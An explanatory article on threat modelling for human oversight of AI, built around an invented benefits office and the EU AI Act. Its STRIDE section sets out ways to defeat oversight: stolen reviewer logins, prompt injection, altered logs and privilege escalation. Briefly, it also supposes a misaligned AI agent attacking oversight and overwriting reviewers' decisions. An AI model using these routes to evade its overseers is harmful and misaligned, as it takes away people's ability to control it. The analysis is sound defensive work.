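# Threat modelling for human oversight of AI systems

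## What is human oversight of an AI system, and what is a threat model of it?

In human oversight of an AI system, people monitor the system, usually while it runs, and intervene to reduce the risks it creates. Organisations rely on it in fields such as medicine and public administration, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. A threat model of human oversight is a structured description of the parts of the oversight arrangement, what needs protection, what could go wrong and what the organisation will do about it. Analysts write it before harm occurs, while changes are easier to make.

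Some definitions of human oversight are broader than others. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines it as supervision of a system by one or more people, who usually have the authority to change what the system does or what effects it has. Several of the same researchers took part in a seminar in summer 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German meeting centre for computer science, which produced a narrower definition. The seminar's report, *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), defines human oversight as the human activity of monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening in them, typically at runtime, with the aim of sufficiently mitigating risks.

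Under the Dagstuhl definition, people who watch a system and try to prevent harm are performing oversight even if they fail. Threat modelling depends on this distinction between aim and success because it examines oversight that exists on paper and in the staffing plan but does not work. The seminar's working group on the definition also described human oversight as the last layer of risk mitigation. Testing and technical safeguards come before it, so the errors that reach a person tend to be the ones that were not caught earlier.

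### Reviewers, users and the moment of review

A reviewer is a person whom an organisation assigns to check an AI system's outputs or actions and to correct or stop them. Many papers call reviewers "oversight personnel". The reviewer need not be the person who operates the system. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, gives the example of a patient who uses a chatbot for mental-health support. The patient is the user, and the reviewer is someone else who watches the conversations for danger, such as a patient who begins to talk about suicide. Langer and colleagues make the same distinction and suggest that AI in psychotherapy may need a control room from which staff can intervene in a conversation.

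The patient hasn't taken on a duty to judge the chatbot, and may be in a poor state to do so. Some uses of the word "oversight" do include people without such a duty. At the Dagstuhl seminar, Motahhare Eslami of Carnegie Mellon University used "everyday oversight" for users' efforts to investigate and publicise an algorithm's failures, and she argued that users bring up harms that formal audits miss. Such reports are useful to reviewers, but an organisation can hardly plan a safeguard around them, because it can't assign, train or schedule the people who send them.

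In many workplaces, one person holds both roles. The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg pointed out at the seminar that the people who oversee a system under the AI Act may be employees who use it for their own work. A reviewer also doesn't have to be an expert in the task. In a hospital, for example, one person might monitor the technical functions of a diagnostic system as a whole while doctors judge its individual outputs.

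People can review an AI system's outputs at different stages. With approval, known as "human in the loop", an output has no effect until a person accepts it. With monitoring, or "human on the loop", the system acts without waiting while a person watches and can intervene. One working group at Dagstuhl discussed a remote operator responsible for a fleet of driverless cars, who would handle critical situations while the car made decisions that could not wait. People can also inspect an output after it has taken effect, for instance because the person it concerns has contested it. Any of these checks may cover every output or only a sample.

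The effect of an absent or inattentive reviewer depends on when review happens. Work that needs prior approval piles up without taking effect if nobody approves it, while a system that is only monitored keeps acting even if nobody is watching. Inspection afterwards cannot prevent the first harm, though it may reverse it and prevent the next one. Partly for that reason, most of the recent literature uses "human oversight" narrowly, to mean work done while the system runs.

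### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

A person can be in the right place at the right moment and still not be useful. Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be mitigating risk, and they identify four conditions a reviewer must meet to achieve it.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A reviewer lacks it if the stop button does not work or if the organisation ignores the reviewer's objections by default. The paper calls such ineffective options "pseudo-options". Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and which intervention would help. A physician with little experience of a disease may lack this access because she cannot tell when a diagnostic system has got the disease wrong.

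Self-control means that reviewers can decide on a course of action and follow it through. A reviewer can lose it in a job such as watching autonomous vehicles, which can be so uneventful that a normal person's mind drifts. Lack of sleep has a similar effect. A worker who hits the stop button by reflex, milliseconds before a robot injures a colleague, still has self-control, because speed alone does not remove it. Ditz and colleagues add coercion to the things that do, since a reviewer who acts under threat is carrying out somebody else's decision. The last condition, fitting intentions, is that the reviewer wants to reduce the risks in question. A racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly does not meet this condition. This reviewer may have all the power, knowledge and self-control the job requires, but uses them to make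 the outcome worse.

The central claim is that a reviewer is effective if and only if all four conditions hold. The conditions are necessary because a person can reliably avert a risk only if some available action would avert it, and if the person is able to take that action, knows that the risk is imminent and which action to take, and wants to take it. Someone who rejects outputs at random will stop a few bad ones by luck, but not reliably.

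Sufficiency is harder to assess because the definitions use vague terms. Causal power requires a "sufficient" causal connection, epistemic access requires "sufficient" knowledge, and intentions must be "fitting" for the role. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge this vagueness but consider it essential because contexts differ. A factory robot may need a stop button, whereas for software that recommends university applicants, it might be enough that a person can disregard the recommendation and report the problem. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, so calling a reviewer effective means "effective enough" for the context, and they don't specify how much is enough.

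This flexibility makes the claim hard to refute by observation. If a reviewer seems to meet every condition and still misses an error, a defender of the definition can always reply that the reviewer's knowledge must have been insufficient. The four conditions are therefore best read as a definition and a checklist, and evidence about how often real reviewers lose each of them has to come from elsewhere. The conditions can also be grouped differently. In a talk at Dagstuhl, Langer and Sterz treated self-control as part of power and listed three conditions, while the seminar's working group kept four. The longer list is more helpful as a checklist, because a broken button and an exhausted reviewer need different fixes.

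According to the authors, causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also exactly what makes a person morally responsible for an outcome. By this reasoning, an organisation that withholds any of these from its reviewers has no grounds for holding the reviewers morally responsible when harm follows. The authors warn against reading this as a statement of legal liability.

### An invented example: the benefits office

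An invented example with fixed numbers makes the later arguments easier to test. A public agency pays welfare benefits and uses a model to flag claims that it should stop paying. In an eight-hour day the model flags 320 claims, 16 of them wrongly because the claimants are entitled to the money. Three reviewers share the flags and spend four minutes on each. The payment stops if the reviewer confirms the flag and continues if the reviewer rejects it.

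This is oversight by approval of each output, and the claimants are neither users nor reviewers. Reviewing 320 flags at four minutes each takes 1,280 minutes a day. Three reviewers working eight hours each have 1,440 minutes, which leaves 160 minutes, or about 53 per reviewer, for breaks, telephone calls and difficult files. If they share the work evenly, each reviewer sees about 107 flags a day, of which five or six are wrong, or roughly one every hour and a half.

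A reviewer who confirmed every flag without reading it would be right 95 per cent of the time, since 304 of the 320 flags are correct. But 16 households a day would still lose money they are entitled to. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of oversight in this office. A better measure is how many of the 16 wrong flags the reviewers catch.

Here, the four conditions depend on whether the screen shows enough of the file to reveal a wrong flag, whether a rejection keeps the payment going, whether the person can stay attentive through 107 cases, and whether the person wants to find the errors or to clear the queue. The definition leaves the office to decide whether four minutes gives "sufficient" epistemic access. The lawyers at the Dagstuhl seminar similarly held that any threshold of sufficient oversight requires a normative judgement.

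### Threats, vulnerabilities and hazards

Threat modelling and its vocabulary come from computer security. The 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a threat as any circumstance or event with the potential to harm, through an information system, an organisation's operations or assets, individuals, other organisations or the nation. A vulnerability is a weakness that allows a threat to cause harm. The guide includes weaknesses in governance structures and business processes as well as in software. If the benefits office treated every flag still unanswered at closing time as confirmed, that rule would be a vulnerability, even if the computers worked perfectly.

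NIST's glossary defines an attack surface as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. In the benefits office, it includes the reviewers' login, the connection that brings claim files to their screens, and the reviewers themselves, whom an outsider could bribe or threaten. Safety engineers start instead from the hazard, a state of the system that can lead to harm when other circumstances are unfavourable. In the same office, a wrong flag that a reviewer has confirmed is a hazard, and the harm is a household going without its payment. Unlike an attack surface, a hazard does not presuppose an attacker, because it can arise without anyone intending it.

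Authors also disagree about whether a "threat" requires an attacker. Ditz and colleagues describe threat modelling as examining a system from the viewpoint of malicious actors. The security consultant Adam Shostack mentions an even narrower everyday sense, the promise of future violence, in a footnote to his threat modelling guide. The official definitions are wider. NIST's glossary entry *threat* collects more than twenty wordings from government publications, none of which requires an attacker. InterPARES Trust's entry *threat*, in a terminology database for the study of records, quotes an internet security glossary that divides threats into intentional and accidental.

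The wider sense suits human oversight better. NIST gives the example of a server that goes offline, which could happen because of a flood of hostile requests, a malicious administrator, an administrative mistake, a hardware fault or a power cut. In the benefits office, any of these could leave the reviewers with a blank screen, and claimants would suffer the same delay or wrong decision whatever the cause. An analyst who looked only for attackers would also miss tired reviewers and badly designed forms. From here on, a threat is anything, deliberate or accidental, that could remove one of the four conditions or disable the oversight process.

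However, attackers differ from hazards such as power cuts because they adapt. An adversary who meets a safeguard changes the timing, target or method of the attack, which NIST calls "threat shifting". Past frequency is a fair guide to future power cuts but a weak guide to what a determined attacker will try next. The sensible response is to keep one list of threats and record the source of each.

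### Effective oversight and secure oversight

The same difference explains why effective oversight and secure oversight are separate questions. If the three reviewers are rested and well informed and catch 15 of the 16 wrong flags, their oversight is effective on an ordinary day. It is still insecure if an outsider can easily steal their login, because an intruder posing as a reviewer could stop or release payments at will. In an office with excellent protection against intruders, oversight is secure but ineffective if the reviewers confirm every flag without reading it, because all 16 wrong flags go through.

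The two questions also call for different evidence. An office can measure effectiveness by counting the errors that reviewers catch, but even a high catch rate would not reveal the weak login. Somebody has to look for ways an attacker could get in. Ditz and colleagues argue that research has concentrated on effectiveness and neglected security, and that oversight can add risk because it creates a privileged position for an attacker to capture. They connect the two questions by treating the four conditions as assets, meaning things that need protection, alongside the traditional security goals of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Many of the possible attacks on oversight would work by removing one of the four conditions.

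### The four steps of threat modelling

*Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) presents the four steps of the procedure as questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, how the team will respond, and whether it did the job well.

The analysts first scope the system. They draw a diagram of its people and processes, the information that passes between them and the boundaries where rights change, and they list the assets. For the benefits office, the diagram would include the model, the review screen, the three reviewers, their managers and the payment system. The analysts also decide what to leave out. Reviewers never see the claims that the model should have flagged but didn't, so they cannot correct those errors. If the threat model covers only the review process, the analysts have to state this limitation or widen the scope.

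The next step is to search for threats. Checklists such as STRIDE, which covers six kinds of attack, and STPA, a hazard analysis that needs no attacker, can help. Shostack prefers the question "What can go wrong?" to "What's a threat?" because it draws more answers from more people and causes fewer arguments over terms. For example, a reviewer in the benefits office may know that one field on the screen is usually out of date but never have thought of it as a threat. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement of principles by fifteen practitioners, also warns against focusing too much on adversaries.

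The analysts then choose countermeasures. An organisation can reduce a risk, remove its cause, transfer it to another party or knowingly accept it. The benefits office might accept an hour's outage that only delays decisions, but not one that stops payments by default.

Checking the result is the easiest step to neglect. Ditz and colleagues handle it only implicitly, in their discussion. For Shostack, it means asking whether the work was effective and efficient and, over a longer period, whether incidents became fewer or less severe. Analysts also have to repeat the check because, as NIST notes, systems and their surroundings change and every risk assessment is valid only for a limited time. If the benefits office later allowed its reviewers to confirm flags from home, their login would be reachable from outside the building, and the analysts would have to redraw the boundary and look for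 threats again.

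## What do laws and standards require?

Part of this analysis may soon be legally required in the European Union. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Under it, as under the EU's older product-safety laws, whoever puts a product on the market must first make sure that it meets a list of requirements. The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system in its work. The invented benefits office is a deployer and the company that sold it the model is the provider, but an office that built its own model would be both. Most of the requirements apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including a public authority's decisions to grant or withdraw welfare benefits.

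The office couldn't avoid the rules by arguing that its reviewers, not the model, make the decisions. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement doesn't affect a system's classification because it can't change the system's purpose or field of use.

### What the provider must make possible

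*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider builds some oversight measures into the system and may leave others to the deployer, but must identify both before the system goes on the market.

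The article lists five things that reviewers must be able to do: understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system safely. Of the four conditions for an effective reviewer, this list covers epistemic access and causal power well. It addresses self-control only through automation bias and omits fitting intentions.

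The provider must supply the system in such a way that reviewers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do these things. A provider might claim to meet the point on automation bias with a notice on the benefits screen that the model is sometimes wrong. The notice may not change any decisions, and Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) identifies this as an unsolved problem, as there is no clear standard for when oversight is effective or when an overseer recognises automation bias.

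The passage on automation bias in Article 14 of the EU AI Act concerns how the provider supplies the system. Any duty on the deployer has to come from Article 26, which does not use the term. McNamara's *Threat hunters think about AI risk differently* goes further than the text when it describes automation bias as a risk that Article 14 obliges deployers to manage actively, though this is sensible advice for a deployer.

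Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, has an extra rule. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate checks matter because a second person who simply countersigns the first person's answer adds little. But the rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these fields, a false match could lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border.

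### What the deployer must organise

*Article 26*, in the European Commission's edition, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Those logs could later show how often reviewers overrode the system, if the provider designed them to record overrides.

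"Authority" is probably the most useful word here for reviewers. If a manager in the benefits office reversed every rejection, the reviewers would lack authority even if their job descriptions granted it. "Necessary support" is vaguer. The article sets no caseload limit or minimum time per case, and it lets deployers organise their own staff and resources when they carry out the provider's measures.

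The division of duties also leaves some systems with no one to act as deployer. Langer and colleagues report that Lauber-Rönsberg gave the example of smart toys at the Dagstuhl seminar. Private end-users have no duty of oversight under the Act, so a toy in a family home may have a provider but no deployer.

### Risk management and cybersecurity

*Article 9*, in the European Commission's edition, requires a risk management system that runs throughout the life of a high-risk AI system. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimate them, adopt measures against them and regularly review the process. These steps are close to the four steps of threat modelling. Wherever technically feasible, the provider must remove or reduce a risk through design before using other controls, information or training. It must also consider the knowledge and training it can expect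 of the deployer's staff and the setting in which they will use the system. The remaining risk must be acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

Before release, the provider must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. The tests must ensure that the system complies with every requirement in the same section of the Act, including Article 14.

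Article 15 of the EU AI Act, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. The article lists attacks specific to AI, such as inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes and tampering with training data, but it does not list attacks on the people who oversee the system.

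### Do these articles require a threat model of oversight?

No sentence in the four articles requires a threat model, so the case for such a duty has to combine several provisions. A provider could foresee the harm to a household that loses its benefits because a tired reviewer confirmed a wrong flag. The provider must consider who will use its system and where, and must test whether people can effectively oversee it. It is hard to see how a provider could do this honestly without asking how oversight might fail. Together, the articles come close to requiring a threat model for the parts that the provider designs, such as the screen and the stop function.

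Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or development, or by supplying adequate technical information. This mostly excludes risks from staffing, performance targets and managers who overrule reviewers. Those are the deployer's responsibility, but Article 26 does not require deployers to analyse them in advance.

The law also covers attackers only in part. appliedAI Institute's *Risk Management System* reads Article 9 as requiring an assessment of use by a malicious actor. The text refers only to "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The definition in Springlex's *Article 9 Risk management system*, an unofficial annotated copy, ties this to foreseeable human behaviour. Deliberate misuse can be foreseeable, so the reading is plausible, but a person who bribes a reviewer isn't using the AI system at all. For the benefits office, the provisions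 therefore cover some threats and not others.

| Failure in the benefits office | Who can best prevent it | Nearest provision | Duty to analyse it in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen omits a document that proves entitlement | Provider | Articles 9 and 14 | Yes, by inference |
| An intruder takes over a reviewer's login | Provider and deployer | Article 15 | Probably, if the login is part of the AI system |
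| Reviewers get four minutes for files that need ten | Deployer | Article 26 ("support") | Not in Article 26 |
| A manager penalises rejections | Deployer | Article 26 ("authority") | Not in Article 26 |
| An outsider bribes a reviewer | Deployer | None directly | No |

Article 27 narrows the gap for public bodies by requiring them to assess the effect on fundamental rights and describe how they will implement human oversight before they first use most high-risk systems from Annex III. An agency could include a full threat model in that document, but the wording gives an inspector little ground to object if the agency describes only its three reviewers and their working hours.

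### When the rules apply, and what guidance exists

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including welfare decisions, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 at the latest. A benefits office that bought its model in 2026 and left it unchanged could therefore wait almost four years before complying.

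The legislators partly attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that harmonised standards translate the Act's requirements into technical specifications and help providers demonstrate compliance. Once the EU has published a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. In May 2026 the standard on human oversight was still in development. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft as covering terminology, requirements and guidance, primarily for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. The standard is therefore likely to help companies that sell AI systems more than the organisations that supply the human reviewers.

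The draft standard on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to the European standards bodies' members for comment in the same month. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that, to save time, those bodies have allowed certain AI standards to skip the final vote if the consultation has a positive outcome. They then deal with any comments in the next version, so a first edition could appear with known criticisms unanswered.

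Official guidance is also unfinished. The Commission's May 2026 draft covers which systems are high-risk, and the final version is expected by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that separate guidelines on compliance are to follow. The Omnibus requires the Commission's guidelines to cover Article 26 as well as Articles 8 to 15, so they could eventually explain what "authority" and "support" mean in practice. Meanwhile, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has issued a guideline on Article 14.

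### A contrast from Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has guidelines on AI risk management. They urge financial institutions to match their controls to their risk exposure and to the scale and nature of their AI use, according to Wei You Pan, a technology executive at the software company MongoDB, in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*. A separate MAS framework, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, covers AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by using software tools. It gives guidance on authorising and recording an agent's actions and on escalating them to a person.

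Pan goes further and argues that a bank should be able to explain which risk each human checkpoint controls. He cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running costs of one banking customer-service agent. Linking every checkpoint to a risk would be a good start on a threat model and would reveal checkpoints that control no risk. But Pan presents this as his own recommendation, not an MAS rule, and he works for a vendor that may gain if banks automate more.

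### Can reviewers do what the rules ask of them?

Both the EU and the Singapore rules assume that people can oversee AI usefully if an organisation gives them suitable tools and a suitable role. Ben Green (2022) disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies and concluded, from evidence on how people use algorithms, that people cannot perform the oversight the policies call for. He also argued that such policies do harm, because having a reviewer can give an agency a false sense of security about adopting a flawed tool and let the agency and its vendor avoid responsibility for the results.

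Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and provide empirical evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then review these justifications, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. The benefits office might have to run a trial that included flags known to be wrong before the model affected any payments. If the reviewers caught only 4 of 16 wrong flags, the office could not present human review as a safeguard.

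In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Johann Laux (2024) starts from similar evidence. He accepts that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives, but proposes redesigning the institution around them. Democracies also give power to fallible people, and they limit the damage by building distrust into their procedures. Laux derives six principles from this tradition, including giving reasons for decisions, limiting how long people hold a role and making decisions collectively.

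These principles work best against failures that differ from person to person, such as a lapse of attention, a prejudice or a bribe. They help less when every reviewer sees the same screen with the same document missing, because a second reviewer will probably confirm the wrong flag. They also take time, and the benefits office has only 160 spare minutes a day for 320 flags, or half a minute each. That is hardly enough to write a reason and far too little for a second review.

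Green's position also has limits. Evidence that people usually fail at oversight under existing policies doesn't prove that they must fail under every arrangement, and his own proposal would be pointless if no arrangement could pass the test. A trial also becomes outdated when the model or the workload changes. A low catch rate isn't decisive by itself, either. If caseworkers wrongly stopped 20 payments a day without the model, 12 uncaught errors a day would be an improvement.

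The two proposals are compatible, and Green's has to come first. Laux offers ways to design oversight, but an agency can't tell from a design whether reviewers will catch errors or when it should stop using the tool. The AI Act has elements of both. The two-person check for biometric matches is the kind of collective decision Laux favours. The testing that Article 9 requires before release resembles Green's demand for evidence, except that the provider chooses the thresholds and may never have met the deployer's staff. Article 26 doesn't require the benefits office to count how many of the 16 wrong flags its own reviewers catch, unless the provider's instructions call for it.

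## Where could an attacker interfere with an oversight process?

The AI Act requires providers to protect high-risk AI systems against attack, but an attacker might find it easier to target a system's human reviewers or the software they use. Ditz and colleagues mention criminals who want a ransom and governments that want to damage another country's critical infrastructure. Such attackers could disable oversight, or take control of it and use the reviewers' powers to cause harm.

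To find where an attacker could interfere, the authors model human oversight as if it were a computer application and apply the standard steps of threat modelling. They designed the model to fit many kinds of oversight rather than examining a particular workplace, and they leave each organisation to add its own hardware, software and procedures.

### Mapping the people, systems and information

The analysis starts with a data flow diagram, which shows who sends what information to whom. The diagram contains the AI system, the oversight software, the reviewers and three outside parties: users, superiors and an external advisory board. The users may be people or other IT systems. The superiors are anyone in the organisation with authority over the reviewers, such as management. The advisory board defines the goals of oversight and which actions are appropriate, as an ethics board might.

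Ditz and colleagues draw the reviewers as a process, the symbol for a working part of the system, because the reviewers play an active role. Analysts normally draw people as outside parties. The reviewers have more connections than any other part of the diagram.

| Connection | What passes along it | Privilege boundary? | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users and AI system | Inputs to the system, outputs to the users | Yes | The claims database sends files to the model |
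| Users and reviewers | Feedback and reports to the reviewers | Yes | Payment staff report a strange series of flags |
| AI system and reviewers | Data on the system's operation to the reviewers, interventions to the system | Yes | The model sends flags, and reviewers confirm or reject them |
| Reviewers and oversight software | Data on the system's operation to the software, decision support to the reviewers | No | The review screen shows the claim file and the reason for the flag |
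| Reviewers and superiors | Reports to the superiors, instructions to the reviewers | Yes | Managers receive daily totals and set working rules |
| Advisory board and reviewers | Guidelines to the reviewers | Yes | Outside experts advise on how to treat doubtful evidence |

The authors count the right to intervene among the rights that change at a privilege boundary. Reviewers can stop or correct the AI system, so they rank above it. The advisory board has no privileges inside the system and ranks lowest, followed in ascending order by the users, the AI system, the reviewers and the superiors. Analysts pay close attention to these boundaries because anything that crosses one from below could carry an attack into a more powerful part of the system.

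The benefits office would have to change the diagram before using it. The published version shows monitoring, in which the AI system sends its outputs straight to the users while the reviewers watch and intervene. The office requires approval, so flags must go to the reviewers first, and only confirmed flags may continue to the payment system. The connection between the reviewers and the payment system, probably the most important one in the office, is missing from the general diagram.

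The next step is to list the entry points, where someone can gain access, and the exit points, through which information can leave. The entry points are the users' login, the reviewers' separate login, and whatever technical or organisational access superiors have through their position. The corresponding exit points are the AI system's outputs, the response to a reviewer's login attempt, and the reports that superiors receive.

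The list has no separate entry points for two connections that cross a privilege boundary, the users' reports to the reviewers and the advisory board's guidelines. This is a weakness, because an attacker without a login could use a forged guideline to tell the office's reviewers to distrust a valid type of certificate.

The analysts also list two physical assets and seven abstract ones. The physical assets are the reviewers' credentials and any sensitive user data that reviewers need for their decisions, which in the benefits office would be data about claimants. Three of the abstract assets come from general computer security: confidentiality (unauthorised people cannot read sensitive information), integrity (data and functions are correct), and availability (the oversight system works whenever people need it). The other four are the conditions for an effective reviewer.

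In this list, epistemic access means understanding how the AI system works. A reviewer in the benefits office also has to understand the claim, so the office should protect the accuracy of the claim files as carefully as the model's documentation.

### Six kinds of attack

After completing the diagram, Ditz and colleagues use the STRIDE checklist to search for threats. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg described STRIDE in a Microsoft publication in 1999. Its six categories are spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

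In spoofing, an attacker acts under a false identity, usually with somebody else's credentials. The reviewers' login is the obvious target because it carries extensive rights. An attacker might obtain it by deceiving a reviewer or intercepting a poorly secured remote connection. With one stolen login, an intruder in the benefits office could see about 107 claim files a day and decide whether to stop the payments, and the log would show a reviewer's name beside every decision.

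According to the paper, this kind of spoofing threatens confidentiality and self-control, because the reviewer no longer controls the actions that the system records as hers. The claim about self-control is strained. The attack may happen while the real reviewer is asleep at home, without affecting her ability to control her own actions. The office has instead lost the integrity of its decisions and records. Calling this a loss of self-control could lead the office to offer the reviewer rest or relief when it should protect her account better.

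Tampering means changing data or the behaviour of a system. An attacker could use prompt injection, which hides hostile instructions in the material the AI system processes, or could alter the training data or the model itself before the organisation receives it. The system then loses integrity because it no longer works as intended. The reviewers lose epistemic access because what they have learnt about the system is no longer true, and they may not know it.

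Suppose the reviewers in the benefits office have noticed that most wrong flags concern self-employed people with irregular incomes. If someone alters the model so that it also flags people who have recently moved house, the reviewers will keep looking closely at irregular incomes and may confirm the new errors. An attacker could also tamper with the review screen, for example by changing a claimant's income figure on its way to the reviewer. The paper's definition of tampering includes interference with data in transit, but its examples all concern the AI system. The authors cite research on manipulated explanations in their background section but don't return to it when they discuss tampering.

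Repudiation usually means that someone can deny an action because no reliable record of it exists. Ditz and colleagues use the term more broadly, for prohibited operations that an attacker can carry out because the organisation tracks them poorly. They include bribery and coercion in this category. A bribe removes fitting intentions because the reviewer acts for money, while coercion removes self-control. Either can also compromise the organisation's confidentiality and integrity.

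A bribed reviewer in the benefits office might reject one correct flag a day to let a fraudulent claim continue. A reviewer who caught every error would reject five or six flags a day, so one more would hardly stand out. If reviewers could also edit the log, investigators might never find the decision. A reliable log would help investigators trace the decision but would not prevent the bribe.

Information disclosure means reading stored or transmitted data without permission. It threatens confidentiality and both physical assets. The connections most attractive to an attacker are those between the AI system and the reviewers and between the reviewers and their software, because the data on them reveal how oversight works. In the benefits office, an intruder could read about claimants' incomes and illnesses. Someone planning fraud might be more interested in the reviewers' decision rules,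 which would show what evidence persuades them to reject a flag. This is the only STRIDE category for which the paper lists no loss of any of the four conditions, since the reviewers could still do their job well while someone copied the files.

In a denial-of-service attack, the attacker makes a system unavailable, for instance by flooding it with traffic or causing it to crash. Reviewers who lose their software lose epistemic access, because they depend on it to understand what the AI system is doing. If they work away from the AI system and lose their network connection, they lose causal power as well.

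If the review screen at the benefits office went down for even one hour, the three reviewers would lose a combined 180 minutes of work, and they have only 160 minutes to spare. Five of the day's 320 flags would remain unanswered at closing time even if nobody took a break. The office's rule for unanswered flags would determine whether those five payments were stopped without review.

Elevation of privilege means gaining rights that the system did not grant, usually after an initial break-in. In the paper's example, an attacker manipulates an AI system into ignoring its safeguards, and the AI system acquires rights similar to those of the oversight system. It could then overwrite the reviewers' interventions, which would remove the reviewers' causal power. In the benefits office, the model's account should only be able to propose that a payment stop. If a configuration error let the account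 write directly to the payment system, an attacker who controlled the account could stop a payment even after a reviewer had rejected the flag. The "reject" button still on the reviewer's screen would be what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.

Ditz and colleagues also consider the possibility that a misaligned AI agent could itself act as an attacker and threaten several of the same assets.

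### The proposed countermeasures

The paper recommends six countermeasures, most of them standard in computer security. It explicitly matches encryption, network management and training to particular threats. The table's matches for the other three follow from the paper's descriptions.

| Countermeasure | How it works | Threats it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion detection | Sensors collect data from computers and networks, and software searches the data for signs of attack | Attacks that begin with a break-in, especially elevation of privilege |
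| Encryption | Outsiders cannot read the data they intercept | Spoofing, tampering and information disclosure |
| Network management | Monitoring separates hostile traffic from normal traffic, and filters limit it | Denial of service |
| Transparency | The organisation has access to information on the system's components, training data and dependencies | Tampering, especially through suppliers |
| Training | Reviewers learn to recognise, resist and report deception, threats and bribes | Spoofing through deception; bribery and coercion |
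| Red teaming | An independent group imitates attackers to find weaknesses | Potentially all six categories |

Unlike the other measures, red teaming finds weaknesses without fixing them. The paper recommends repeating it throughout the system's life because software keeps changing after release. In the benefits office, a red team might discover that the model's account can write to the payment system, but somebody would still have to remove that permission.

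Transparency needs limits, because the paper also counts the reviewers' decision protocols among the information that needs protection. The benefits office could ask its supplier for a full list of the model's components and still keep the reviewers' detailed checks from the public.

Training probably helps more against coercion than against bribery. A reviewer under threat usually still wants to do the job properly and needs a safe way to report what is happening, for which the paper recommends escalation procedures and secure whistleblowing channels. A reviewer who has accepted a bribe generally knows that it is wrong and has a reason to keep quiet. The paper also recommends conflict-of-interest rules and compulsory disclosure, but these mainly help honest people recognise a problem early.

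The benefits office could make bribery less useful by assigning flags at random. If one of three reviewers had been bribed, a particular file would reach that reviewer only one time in three. A second check on a sample of rejections would add a risk of discovery, and the office could take both measures without knowing who is corrupt.

The list is weakest on repudiation. Several of the paper's threats depend on someone altering the log files, yet none of its six countermeasures specifically protects the logs. The data flow diagram may have contributed to this gap, because it has no symbol for stored data. The paper describes one as unnecessary, but an analyst who drew the log as a separate store would have to ask who can write to it or delete from it.

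OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from a non-profit that publishes security advice, is more specific. It recommends logs that nobody can alter, and alerts when someone refuses a high-risk action and then approves it under suspicious circumstances. Ditz and colleagues do not list two other routine protections, a second proof of identity at login and strict limits on what each account can do. These would be the most direct responses to stolen credentials and elevation of privilege.

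There is also little evidence yet on how well any of the six measures protects human oversight. The paper takes them from the general literature on cybersecurity and calls for research on their effectiveness in this setting. Encryption should work much the same whether the data come from a bank or a benefits office. The effect of training is harder to predict, because reviewers may have to recognise deception while working through many other cases.

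### Threats missing from the analysis

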